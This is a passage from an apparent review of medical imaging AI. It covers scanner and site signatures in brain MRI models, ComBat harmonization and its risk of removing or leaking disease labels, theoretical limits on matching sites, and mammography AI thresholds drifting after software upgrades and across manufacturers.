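Training a foundation model on a large, varied collection may not remove site information. For *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Saman Rahbar tested three models on scans from ABIDE I and a second autism collection, ABIDE II. One model had trained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank and another on CT scans. The third had the same design but was untrained, with random internal numbers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers using each model's final layer identified the site in ABIDE I with scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96, respectively. The highest score for age, sex or autism diagnosis at any layer was 0.41.

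Rahbar then shrank each scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 values and gave the grid directly to a classifier, which reached a site score of 0.95. The site signature is therefore in the scan before any network processes it, and it remains when almost all the fine detail is gone. Rahbar had not removed the skull or aligned the heads, so part of this score may come from head shape and position, which Islam and colleagues found very informative.

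The signal comes from the scans, not from training, so developers cannot remove it just by choosing cleaner training data. They have to change the inputs, train the model to discard it, or correct the model's output. The pathology models that became more robust after retraining fit this account, since their developers retrained them specifically to ignore stain and scanner.

Three of these studies used the same ABIDE collections, so they are not fully independent. The 41-site Parkinson's data and the two British studies give the general finding wider support.

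### Scanner, anatomy or case mix

A site probe can pick up differences between sites' patients as well as their machines. Souza and colleagues found that both scanner type and disease status contributed significantly to their site classifier's accuracy. From raw scans, it identified the right site for 93% of healthy people but only 75% of people with Parkinson's. In the audit, by contrast, age, sex and diagnosis alone identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.22. When Rahbar removed the statistical effects of these three variables from the models' outputs, the site score in the deeper layers kept at least 95% of its value.

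These results suggest that the recorded facts explain a small part of the signature. The rest may not all come from the scanner, because people also differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much they move during a scan. Rahbar cites a 2019 study by Yamashita and colleagues, who scanned the same people at several sites and found that differences due to equipment and those due to recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

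Traveling subjects offer a way around this difficulty, since the same people are scanned on every machine. *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI* provides scans of ten people at five sites on six scanners. *Utility of Harmonisation for Fixel‐Based Metrics in Travelling Subjects* reports that ComBat reduced the bias that site, scanner model and protocol introduced into measurements of the brain's nerve fibers.

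HACA3 also does well when the goal is consistent measurement. In *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, it made brain volumes from different scan protocols more consistent than ComBat or another neural network did. This does not contradict the audit, because software can draw the same boundary on two scans, and so measure the same volume, even when their gray levels differ enough for a classifier to separate them. HACA3's advantage may also depend on whom it trained on. It had trained only on adults when *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging* tested it on young people exposed to alcohol before birth. HACA3 visibly evened out the contrast between scanners, but adding a statistical correction made the volumes agree better.

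### Information present and information used

Souza and colleagues say they did not show that a disease classifier uses the shortcut their probes found. To test that, researchers have to change the site signal, or its link to the diagnosis, and see whether the classifier's diagnoses change.

Glocker and colleagues ran an early version of this test with a person's sex in place of a disease. When each of the two studies supplied equal shares of men and women, the classifier predicted sex with 83% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 86% when 80% of one sex came from one study and 80% of the other sex came from the second. It rose to 95% when all the women came from one study and all the men from the other. The brains were no easier to classify, so the classifier was using the study to predict sex.

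The effect was larger when Glocker and colleagues scaled all the brains to a common size, which removed one of the best genuine clues to sex. Accuracy was then 80% with balanced groups and 99% when each study included only one sex. It was as low as 62% when a classifier was trained on one study and tested on the other. How much a network relies on site therefore depends on how much other useful information the images contain, as the pathology slides also suggested.

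*MRI-based Alzheimer's disease prediction via distilling the knowledge in multi-modal data* (2021) reports a different result for models that predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. The researchers corrected the test scans for scanner effects, the same way earlier studies had corrected for age, and reran the trained models on them. AUC fell by no more than 0.008 in any of twelve comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that their predictions were robust to the scanner. That follows only if the correction removed the scanner signal, and the probe studies give reason to doubt that a simple adjustment would.

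In their 2024 Parkinson's study, Souza and colleagues measured both scanner information and diagnostic performance. The traveling model maintained its diagnostic performance after adversarial removal, so its diagnoses had not depended on the scanner information that was removed, at least for patients from centers in the training data.

Rahbar removed the site from the frozen models' outputs and tested the result at sites left out of training. One method, which repeatedly trains a site classifier and deletes the features it relies on, lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07. ComBat lowered it to 0.00, but that figure may overstate ComBat's success. Rahbar's scale records below-chance scores as zero, which would hide the ones that Marzi and colleagues traced to improper fitting. Neither method significantly improved predictions of sex or autism, though balanced accuracy for sex went from 0.58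 to 0.63 after the first method. The models' averaged outputs held little clinical information to begin with, so there was little for a shortcut to distort or for its removal to reveal.

Removing site information harmed segmentation, in which a network outlines the parts of the brain. Rahbar trained a decoder to draw the outlines from the frozen model's features and scored their overlap with reference outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Deleting the site features from the model's last layer changed nothing. Deleting them from all five layers cut the overlap at unfamiliar sites from 0.84 to 0.18 (from 0.88 to 0.04 for the thalamus), while deleting the same number of randomly chosen features left it at 0.83. The features that identify the site evidently also describe anatomy, so this drop does not show that the decoder had taken a shortcut. Its score before the deletion suggests that it had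 not, because it had trained on scans from only two sites and still reached 0.84 at sites it had never seen.

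## Whether harmonization removes the disease along with the site

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their machines, and both differences affect the same measurements. Harmonization that makes data from two sites alike without separating these causes may therefore remove signs of disease. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in ComBat, because its whole correction is a short formula.

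### How ComBat estimates a site's effect

ComBat comes from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches, and is now the standard way to harmonize measurements taken from MRI scans. Its model of a single measurement, such as the volume of one brain region, is

y = α + x·β + γ + δ·ε

Here y is the patient's measurement, and α is the average over all sites. x is the patient's known traits, such as age and sex, and β is the effect of each trait. The site adds an offset γ and multiplies the random noise ε by a scale δ. Each site has its own γ and δ for each measurement, but the model assumes β is the same at every site.

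The software estimates and removes the site terms in four steps:

1. A regression on the data from all sites estimates the average, the effects of the known traits and a rough offset for each site. The software subtracts the average and the trait effects from every measurement and divides the remainder by its typical spread.
2. For each site and measurement, the average of these remainders gives a raw offset, and their variance gives a raw scale.
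3. The software pulls each raw estimate toward the site's typical value across all measurements.
4. It subtracts the offset from each patient's remainder, divides by the scale, and adds the average and the trait effects back.

The third step, known as borrowing strength, helps sites with few patients, whose raw estimates are unreliable. If a scanner raises most measurements, it probably raises this one too. As Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, set out, the adjusted offset is

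γ* = (n·τ²·γ̂ + δ²·μ) / (n·τ² + δ²)

where n is the number of patients at the site, γ̂ is the raw offset, and μ and τ² are the average and variance of the site's raw offsets across all measurements. Suppose the raw offset is 1.0, μ is 0.4, τ² is 0.1 and δ² is 1. With 5 patients the adjusted offset is 0.6, and with 100 patients it is about 0.95, close to the raw value.

Borrowing strength across measurements does not help separate scanner effects from patient differences. A disease that shifts many measurements in the same direction also shifts their average, μ, so the formula treats the shift as more evidence of a scanner effect.

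### Two hospitals with different patients

Suppose a measurement is 100 in healthy people, illness adds 10, and hospital A's scanner adds 5. Hospitals A and B scan equal numbers of people, but 80% of those at A are ill, compared with 20% at B. The table shows the average measurement in each group before and after two corrections.

| Correction | Ill at A | Healthy at A | Ill at B | Healthy at B | Gap between all ill and all healthy people |
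|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 105 | 110 | 100 | 13 |
| Subtract each site's average | 2 | −8 | 8 | −2 | 6.4 |
| Subtract 5 at A | 110 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The uncorrected gap of 13 between ill and healthy people is too large because most of the ill people were at A, where the scanner raises every measurement. The average is 113 at A and 102 at B, a difference of 11. The scanner accounts for 5 of this and A's extra ill patients for the other 6. Subtracting the site averages removes all 11, which reduces the gap to 6.4 and creates a new difference between the sites. A healthy person at A used to measure 5 higher than a healthy person at B, and now measures 6 lower.

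The correction removes more of the disease signal when disease rates differ more between sites. With pneumonia rates of 40% at A and 4% at B, the gap between ill and healthy patients would be 12.6 before correction and 8.1 after. If everyone at A were ill and everyone at B healthy, subtracting the site averages would leave both groups with an average of zero, and the measurement would contain no information about the disease.

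ComBat has the same problem when x includes age and sex but not the diagnosis. The model then has no term for illness, so the difference in illness between the sites becomes part of γ.

### Patients who look normal

Jodoin and colleagues showed this effect in real patients, using 152 people from one site of ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study, of whom 100 were healthy, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 24 had Alzheimer's disease. They harmonized a measure of water diffusion in the brain to match 441 healthy adults in a British study of aging. When they estimated the site's effect from its healthy people alone, the patients' values still differed from those of healthy people. When they estimated it from everyone at the site, the patients' values moved into the normal range.

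A clinic can rarely estimate the scanner effect from healthy people alone, because it scans people with suspected illnesses, often before they are diagnosed. David and Jodoin (2026), in *Robust-ComBat*, measured how much the ill patients distort the correction. They pooled scans from 1,869 people, some healthy and others with one of six conditions, including Alzheimer's disease and brain injury. From half the pool they built 240 artificial sites of 100 people each and added a known scanner effect to each. They then harmonized the data and compared each measurement with its original value.

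The table shows the average of the largest 10% of errors, in standard deviations. For the last column, a small neural network first used 430 diffusion measurements to identify people who were probably ill, and ComBat then estimated the site's effect from everyone else.

| Share of people who were ill | Site effect estimated from healthy people | From everyone | After removing probable patients |
|---|---|---|---|
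| 3% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Including ill people made little difference when they were rare, but it raised the largest errors by more than half when 80% of people were ill. Three other versions of ComBat had the same weakness. Removing probable patients nearly eliminated the extra error, although David and Jodoin advise against aggressive filtering at sites with fewer than 30 people. The artificial scanner effects had exactly the form that ComBat assumes, so errors at real hospitals could be larger. The researchers have not yet tested whether the filtered data lead to better diagnoses.

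Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2021), in *Harmonization with Flow-based Causal Inference*, trained classifiers to recognize Alzheimer's disease from brain volumes in one phase of ADNI and tested them on another. Without harmonization, accuracy was 71.9% in one direction and 70.4% in the other. With ComBat, which was set to preserve the effects of age and sex but not of disease, it was 71.4% and 71.1%. CovBat, a variant that also aligns how measurements vary together, lowered it to 67.4% and 69.1%.

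The proposed method reached 73.7% and 73.3%. It models each measurement as the result of age, sex, site and a remainder specific to the person, then recalculates the measurement as if the person had been scanned at another site. The remainder is meant to preserve traits the model leaves out, such as disease. However, the model assumes that the remainder has the same distribution at every site, which is false when one site has more ill people, so it could produce the same error as ComBat.

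### Protecting the diagnosis leaks the answer

Researchers often try to prevent this loss by adding the diagnosis to the known traits, x. In the two-hospital example, the regression can then compare ill and healthy people within each hospital. It finds a gap of 10 at both and attributes the remaining difference of 5 to the scanner, which restores the true gap.

This works only if each hospital has both ill and healthy people. If everyone at A is ill and everyone at B is healthy, the data contain only the combined difference of 15. An illness effect of 10 and a scanner effect of 5 fit that total, but so do 15 and 0, or 0 and 15. The diagnosis must also mean the same thing at both hospitals. If A counts possible cases as ill and B counts only definite ones, the gap between ill and healthy people will differ between the hospitals for reasons unrelated to the scanner.

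If ComBat protects the diagnosis, a hospital has to enter a new patient's diagnosis before it can harmonize the measurement, but the diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict. ComBat subtracts the effects of the patient's traits, including the diagnosis, then rescales the remainder and adds the effects back.

Suppose A's scanner also makes the noise 1.25 times as large as usual, and a new patient at A measures 112. If a technician enters "healthy", the software subtracts the average of 100 and the scanner's 5, divides the remaining 7 by 1.25 to get 5.6, and adds back the 100 to return 105.6. If the technician enters "ill", the expected value is 110, so the remainder is −3, which becomes −2.4 after division, and the software returns 107.6. Entering "ill" instead of "healthy" raises the result for the same scan by 2, toward the value expected for ill patients.

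The leak comes from the scale correction. If A's noise were the same as the other sites', the software would return 107 whichever diagnosis was entered. A correction that only subtracts the offset therefore needs no diagnosis for new patients, although estimating the offset still requires diagnoses in the training data.

A study with this leak can report high accuracy that no hospital could reproduce. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, harmonized 2,108 scans from 818 ADNI participants with a ComBat-style method. They included the Alzheimer's diagnosis in the harmonization model, then judged the harmonized images partly by how well they predicted the traits in that model. They also tested how well the images predicted cognitive scores, which were not in the model. That is a better test, but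 the scores are still related to the diagnosis. On one cognitive test, people with Alzheimer's averaged 23.3 and healthy people averaged 29.1.

### PrettYharmonize

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, in *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines*, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026, measured both problems and proposed a way around them. Their method, PrettYharmonize, harmonizes each new patient's data once for every possible diagnosis. For a disease that is either present or absent, it works as follows:

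1. The developer splits the training patients into an inner training group and a validation group.
2. ComBat learns the site effects from the inner training group, with the diagnosis protected, and a first model learns to predict the diagnosis from the harmonized data.
3. The software harmonizes each validation patient twice, first as if the patient were healthy and then as if ill, and the first model makes a prediction from each version.
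4. The developer repeats these steps until every training patient has a pair of predictions. A second model then learns to predict the true diagnosis from the pair.
5. For a new patient, the software produces the same two versions and two predictions, and the second model gives the final answer.

The researchers compared PrettYharmonize with unharmonized data and with three other ways of using ComBat. The first preserved differences related to the diagnosis and used the test patients' true labels to harmonize their data. The second did the same and also used the test patients' data to estimate the site effects. The third left the diagnosis out, which avoided leaking the test labels but risked removing differences caused by the disease.

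They tested each approach on data in which the site was closely linked to the label, and on data in which every site had the same mix of labels. For dementia and mild cognitive impairment, for example, the linked data had 100 patients and 10 healthy people at one site, and the reverse at the other. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the models used blood tests from 20 intensive care units to predict whether patients would die in the hospital. In the linked data, all but one patient died at each of ten units, and all but one survived at each of the other ten. The table gives the AUC. It leaves out the version that used test data to estimate site effects because its results were broadly similar to those of the other leaking version.

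| Task and data | No harmonization | ComBat, label not protected | ComBat, true test labels used | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, linked to site | 0.969 | 0.703 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Dementia or impairment, linked | 0.813 | 0.638 | 0.838 | 0.843 |
| Death from sepsis, linked | 0.766 | 0.572 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Sex, balanced | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.921 |
| Dementia or impairment, balanced | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
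| Death from sepsis, balanced | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.691 | 0.710 |

When site and label were linked, ComBat without protection removed much of the useful information in all three tasks. The loss was even clearer when predicting age from brain scans at four sites whose age ranges did not overlap. The average error rose from 6.2 years without harmonization to 15.9 years after unprotected ComBat, because the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. PrettYharmonize reduced the error to 4.1 years, close to the 3.8 and 4.3 years of the two leaking versions.

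These scores do not show that PrettYharmonize would work at another hospital. Nieto and colleagues trained and tested every model on the same sites, so in the linked data a model could score well by recognizing the site. They gave this as the reason unharmonized models did better on linked data than on balanced data. The same explanation could apply to PrettYharmonize, whose AUC for sepsis was 0.859 on linked data and 0.710 on balanced data, although the two sets contained different mixes of patients.

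Under ComBat's formula, a patient's two harmonized versions differ by β·(1 − 1/δ), where β is the effect of the diagnosis and δ is the site's scale. This amount is the same for every patient at a site and usually varies between sites, so the second model might be able to infer the site from the two predictions.

A test on simulated data suggests that PrettYharmonize does not rely heavily on the site. In four datasets where only site effects were related to the label, an ordinary model reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%, while PrettYharmonize reached 52% to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In four other datasets with a real signal and no site effects, PrettYharmonize scored within about 1.5 percentage points of the ordinary model.

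### A limit on any method that matches sites completely

ComBat is only one way to make sites alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a result for any method that converts data from two sites into features and then applies one classifier to both:

error_A + error_B ≥ ½ · [d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(Z_A, Z_B)]²

Here error_A and error_B are the shares of patients the classifier gets wrong at sites A and B, Y is the diagnosis and Z is the features. The function d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The result applies when the diagnoses differ between sites at least as much as the features do.

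If harmonization makes the overall distribution of features identical at both sites, d(Z_A, Z_B) is 0. The right side is then above zero whenever the disease rates differ, so the classifier must make mistakes at one or both sites. With disease rates of 80% and 20%, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.14. This also holds for methods that process each site's data differently, such as image translation that redraws only A's images in B's style.

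Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a simpler and stronger version. If a classifier flags the same share of people in two groups with disease rates p_A and p_B, then

error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

The arithmetic that applies to demographic groups also applies to hospitals. When the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, a single classifier must flag the same share of patients at each. If it flags 50%, it misses illness in at least 30% of all patients at hospital A, where 80% are ill, and wrongly flags at least 30% of all patients at hospital B, where 20% are ill. Flagging more people lowers the minimum error at A but raises it at B by the same amount, so the two error rates always add up to at least 60%. With pneumonia rates of 40% and 4%, they add up to at least 36%, so at least one hospital has an error rate of 18%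 or more.

These limits apply to a classifier that uses the same threshold everywhere. It could still rank patients perfectly within each hospital, with the ill people making up the top 80% of scores at A and the top 20% at B. A separate threshold at each hospital would then remove the errors, but staff would need to know the local disease rate, which they could no longer estimate from the matched features. Critics have a strong case here, because complete matching causes the errors and makes them harder to correct.

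Complete matching can fail even when the disease rates are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, measurements at one site run from −1 to 0, and the ill people are those above −0.5. At the other site they run from 1 to 2, and the ill people are those below 1.5. The rule "ill if between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for everyone. A harmonization method could add 1 at the first site and subtract 1 at the second, so that both run evenly from 0 to 1. But then the ill people are the upper half at one site and the lower half at the other, so any rule that classifies a value correctly at one site misclassifies it at the other.

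Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, argued that complete matching is stricter than necessary. If the same image would receive the same diagnosis at both sites, the training data only need to include every kind of patient seen at the new site, even if the proportions differ. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using adversarial training to make the features from two collections alike. As they removed more of the ten digits from the second collection, the network made more errors on the digits that remained, although its training data still included all ten.

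Johansson and colleagues also noted that a developer without labels from the new site cannot measure how much useful information the matching has removed. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching features among cases with the same label instead of across all cases. In the two-hospital example, this would align A's ill patients with B's and preserve the difference in disease rates.

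### When the correction is sound

Supporters can accept these results and still defend harmonization, because the errors come from treating differences between patients as differences between scanners. If A and B had the same share of ill people, their averages would differ by exactly 5, and subtracting each site's average would leave the true gap of 10. Developers can create this balance by choosing which patients they use to estimate the correction, much as they might rebalance training data.

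In Nieto and colleagues' balanced data, running ComBat without the diagnosis did no noticeable harm, but none of the harmonization methods meaningfully improved prediction at the same sites compared with unharmonized data.

The two groups do not have to match exactly. When Jodoin and colleagues harmonized an artificially altered copy of the British data back to the original, the error stayed low once the age range spanned at least 40 years, and 16 to 32 people were enough for a reasonable result. The correction was much worse when one group contained only men and the other only women. ComBat also failed when a trait had different effects at the two sites. It could not align the British data with data from an American study of healthy volunteers, in which the diffusion measure changed with age at a different rate.

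Traveling subjects avoid the problem of disease mix because their measurements average 5 higher at A whatever illnesses they have. The hospitals can then subtract 5 from every later patient's measurement at A without knowing the diagnosis, even if everyone at A is ill and everyone at B is healthy. Physical calibration has the same advantage because it uses no patients. Nieto and colleagues note that both approaches require costly extra data collection, and that equipment changes over time, so a correction may become inaccurate.

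The sites could still be told apart after a correct repair. Subtracting 5 at A leaves 80% of the people there measuring around 110, compared with 20% at B. A site probe that guessed A for everyone near 110 and B for everyone near 100 would be right 80% of the time. Software could reduce this probe to chance only by removing information about the disease. When hospitals treat different patients, a site probe that does no better than chance can therefore be a sign that harmonization has gone too far.

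## What happens at new hospitals and after equipment upgrades

If shared standards protect AI, a model should keep working when it moves between hospitals that follow them. Breast screening is a good test because national programs take the same X-ray views of every woman and check their machines against common quality requirements. Most medical AI works in less uniform conditions, and several reviews have measured how often it does worse on outside data.

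### The record of external validation

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared how 86 published algorithms performed on their developers' data and on outside data. Seventy of them (81%) did worse on the outside data. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, about 24% of the algorithms lost between 0.05 and 0.10 in AUC, and another 24% lost 0.10 or more. Just under half changed by less than 0.05, and about 5% gained 0.05 or more.

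Yu and colleagues advised caution about the gains because test images may have leaked into the training data. The outside datasets were usually small, and the studies differed too much to combine. The researchers could not explain why performance dropped more for some algorithms than for others. The review shows that algorithms often fail at new hospitals, but it does not show how many of those failures uniform equipment would have prevented.

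AUC can also understate the loss. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies of CT and MRI systems that met their criteria. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03, but one system for detecting neck fractures correctly cleared 70% of outside patients without a fracture, down from 94%, while still catching about 85% of fractures. The outside patients were older, so their anatomy, as well as the scanners, may explain the change.

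Suleman and colleagues attributed the smaller losses in two of the six studies to training at several centers with harmonized protocols. This is weak support for standardization, because the AUC of a prostate MRI system in one of those two studies still fell from 0.95 to 0.91, as large a drop as in any of the studies that reported AUC.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.890, but the estimated plausible range for a study in a new screening program was 0.731 to 0.960. Neither the year of publication nor the way researchers had selected the women explained the spread. The studies also used different rules to set their decision thresholds. Of the nine that reported enough detail, three matched a human reader's false alarm rate, four used a threshold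 from the vendor or the model itself, and two picked the best threshold on the test data, which inflates the result.

### Five identical machines in Aberdeen

The UK invites women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. The standard examination has four images, two of each breast. Two people read the images. In Aberdeen, a third reader settled disagreements. The clinic recalls women with suspicious images for further tests.

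Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, Kheiron Medical Technologies' commercial AI system, on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. The images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. All five met the national quality standards, and the researchers knew of no differences between them. Mia had been trained on images from four manufacturers' machines, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

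Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had set the recall threshold in advance at 0.1117. Mia had an excellent AUC of 0.95, but at that threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the clinic recalled 5.0%.

Kheiron then used a sample of local examinations to set a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's recalls by month, they saw a sudden jump on four of the machines, each on a different date. The file headers, which record how each image was made, showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8–13% on the old version and 24–39% on the new one, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's monthly rate was 4–7% before the upgrade and 3–8% after it.

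This is strong evidence because the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending or in the season would not have reached each machine on the day of its upgrade. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upgrade changed image sharpness in a way that people could hardly see.

Kheiron finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The table compares the results on 45,444 examinations that were not used to set the thresholds. These examinations included 303 cancers found by screening.

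| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers caught | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

The new thresholds spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold had caught. Even with the new thresholds, Mia recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader. Kheiron's staff took part in the study, but academic researchers matched the scores with the diagnoses in a database that the company could not access.

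### Ranking and the operating point

A model can lose the ability to rank patients at a new hospital, or it can still rank them well but give shifted scores, as happened with the prostate network at Stavanger. If a clinic recalls women who score above 0.27 and an upgrade adds 0.15 to every score, the order of the women and the AUC stay the same, but the clinic now also recalls everyone who used to score between 0.12 and 0.27.

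Mia's failure was also mostly a shift in scores, but in the opposite direction, so it flagged healthy women instead of missing cancers. In both cases, the operating point was no longer suitable because of acquisition shift, a change in how the images were made.

This does not show whether Mia used a shortcut. A network that relies mainly on a shortcut ranks patients badly at a new hospital, as the COVID-19 detectors did but Mia did not. A partial shortcut would be harder to detect. Suppose one type of machine had supplied many of the cancers in Mia's training data, and the network raised its estimate for any image with that machine's texture. If an upgrade gave a clinic's images the same texture, every score would rise by a similar amount, and recalls would jump even though the ranking of patients stayed much the same. To test this, researchers would need to know how many cancers each type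 of machine contributed to the training data.

The AUC of 0.95 also covers only cancers that routine screening had found, so it is weak evidence of how well Mia detects cancers that human readers overlook. The researchers separately examined 138 women whose cancers came to light between screening visits. With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 47 of them (34%).

### Twelve sites in London

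A larger study by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found the same pattern with a different AI system. The team, from Google and several British hospitals and universities, tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. They followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared between visits or at the next one. The system caught 54.1% of these cancers and recalled 6.5% of women, while the first human reader caught 43.7% and recalled 5.5%.

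The system performed similarly on machines from three manufacturers, but not on two Hologic models. It recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen. The two models imaged different women, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the upgrades in Aberdeen. But two systems from different companies recalled too many women on the Selenia Dimensions, so a chance difference in patients is a less likely explanation.

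Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 sites belonging to two London screening services, between November 2023 and February 2024. It read 9,266 new examinations, and its answers did not affect anyone's care. The team had set each service's threshold using data from around 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the recall rates and raised the thresholds, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's.

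| Service and period | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment met the target at the first service and missed it at the second. Throughout, the system ranked breasts as well on the new mammograms as on the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. This AUC again covers only cancers found at the screening visit, and the London trial had just 73 of them.

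The team suspected other causes besides the new machines. Human readers had become less likely to recall healthy women, especially at the second service, which would widen the gap between AI and human recalls even if the images had not changed. The mix of cases also changed during the trial, and cancer was more common after the adjustment than before it. Kelly and colleagues expected that new thresholds could handle moderate changes, but that large changes in how hospitals make images might require retraining the model.

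They still concluded that full data standardization would make AI safer and more efficient to use, for reasons that have little to do with how the images look. Eight of the nine screening services they interviewed relied on paper. Readers learned from worksheets which examinations needed a first or second reading, and an AI system cannot read paper worksheets. The national screening software could not automatically record an AI's answer, and it required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not give. The team wanted services to record each step digitally and label DICOM files consistently. Standardizing data exchange in this way would help the right image reach the AI and the answer reach the clinic, but it would not change the difference between the two Hologic models.

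### Exposure, manufacturers and patients

An acquisition standard could instead fix the settings that affect AI most, if researchers knew which they were. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) describes a study of seven features of 28,278 American screening mammograms, including machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness. The researchers tested the 11 best models from an open competition and a combination of them, adjusting for several clinical differences between the women.

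The features affected AI and radiologists differently. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, the combined model's specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, fell by 4.5%, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. More compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3% but did not significantly affect the AI's. Higher X-ray tube voltage went with slightly better specificity for both, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

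A quality standard designed for human readers may therefore allow differences that matter to AI. But the study only observed ordinary screening and did not test the effect of changing the settings. Some of the features also depend partly on the patient. Machines give thick or dense breasts more exposure, so fixing exposure for everyone would make some images worse.

An AI system's AUC can stay nearly the same on different manufacturers' machines even when the share of cancers it catches at a given threshold changes. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* tested one system on two manufacturers' machines and found an AUC of 0.93 on one and 0.92 on the other. At the same threshold, the system caught 90.1% of the cancers on the first and 81.8% on the second.

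A single new threshold is not always enough. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in a Swiss screening program. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100. The best threshold was 37 for Siemens machines, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using these thresholds instead of a single threshold of 23 cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%.

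On the Philips machines, the system with its own threshold caught 27 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists caught 33. Blum and colleagues suspected that the system had seen too few Philips images in training, since most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic. The size of the problem is uncertain because there were so few cancers. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same women they tested them on, which tends to make the AI look better than it is. They suggested that a program might stop using AI on some machines, or equip all its sites with similar machines so that a single threshold would work for all of them.

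Even if hospitals used similar machines, their patients would still differ. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish screening data. They set each system's threshold to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate in one group of women, then applied it to a target group that deliberately differed from the first. The table shows the change compared with a threshold set on the target group itself, with the range across the three systems.

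| Threshold set on | Threshold applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All women screened | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women without extremely dense breasts | All women screened | about +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

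Changing the manufacturer had the largest effect on false alarms, but setting the threshold on the wrong age group also more than doubled them for all three systems. The systems were less accurate for younger women, so matching the radiologists' detection rate in that group required a lower threshold, which flagged far too many women when applied to everyone. A screening program that used the same machine at every site would still need a new threshold if it began inviting women in their forties.

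In Sweden, a threshold suited to GE images flagged too many women scanned on Philips machines, but in Switzerland, a different AI system gave Philips images the lowest scores. An image style that suits one AI product may not suit another, so a program that standardized its images around one product might have to recalibrate when it bought a new one.

### Would a stricter standard have prevented it?

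The standards in Aberdeen set a minimum level of quality but let each manufacturer process its images as it liked. To measure how much variety this allows, Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK, recorded between January 2023 and February 2024. Each of the seven models had two to seven versions of the manufacturer's software in use, and three to ten versions or settings of image processing. The 126 Selenia Dimensions machines ran seven software versions.

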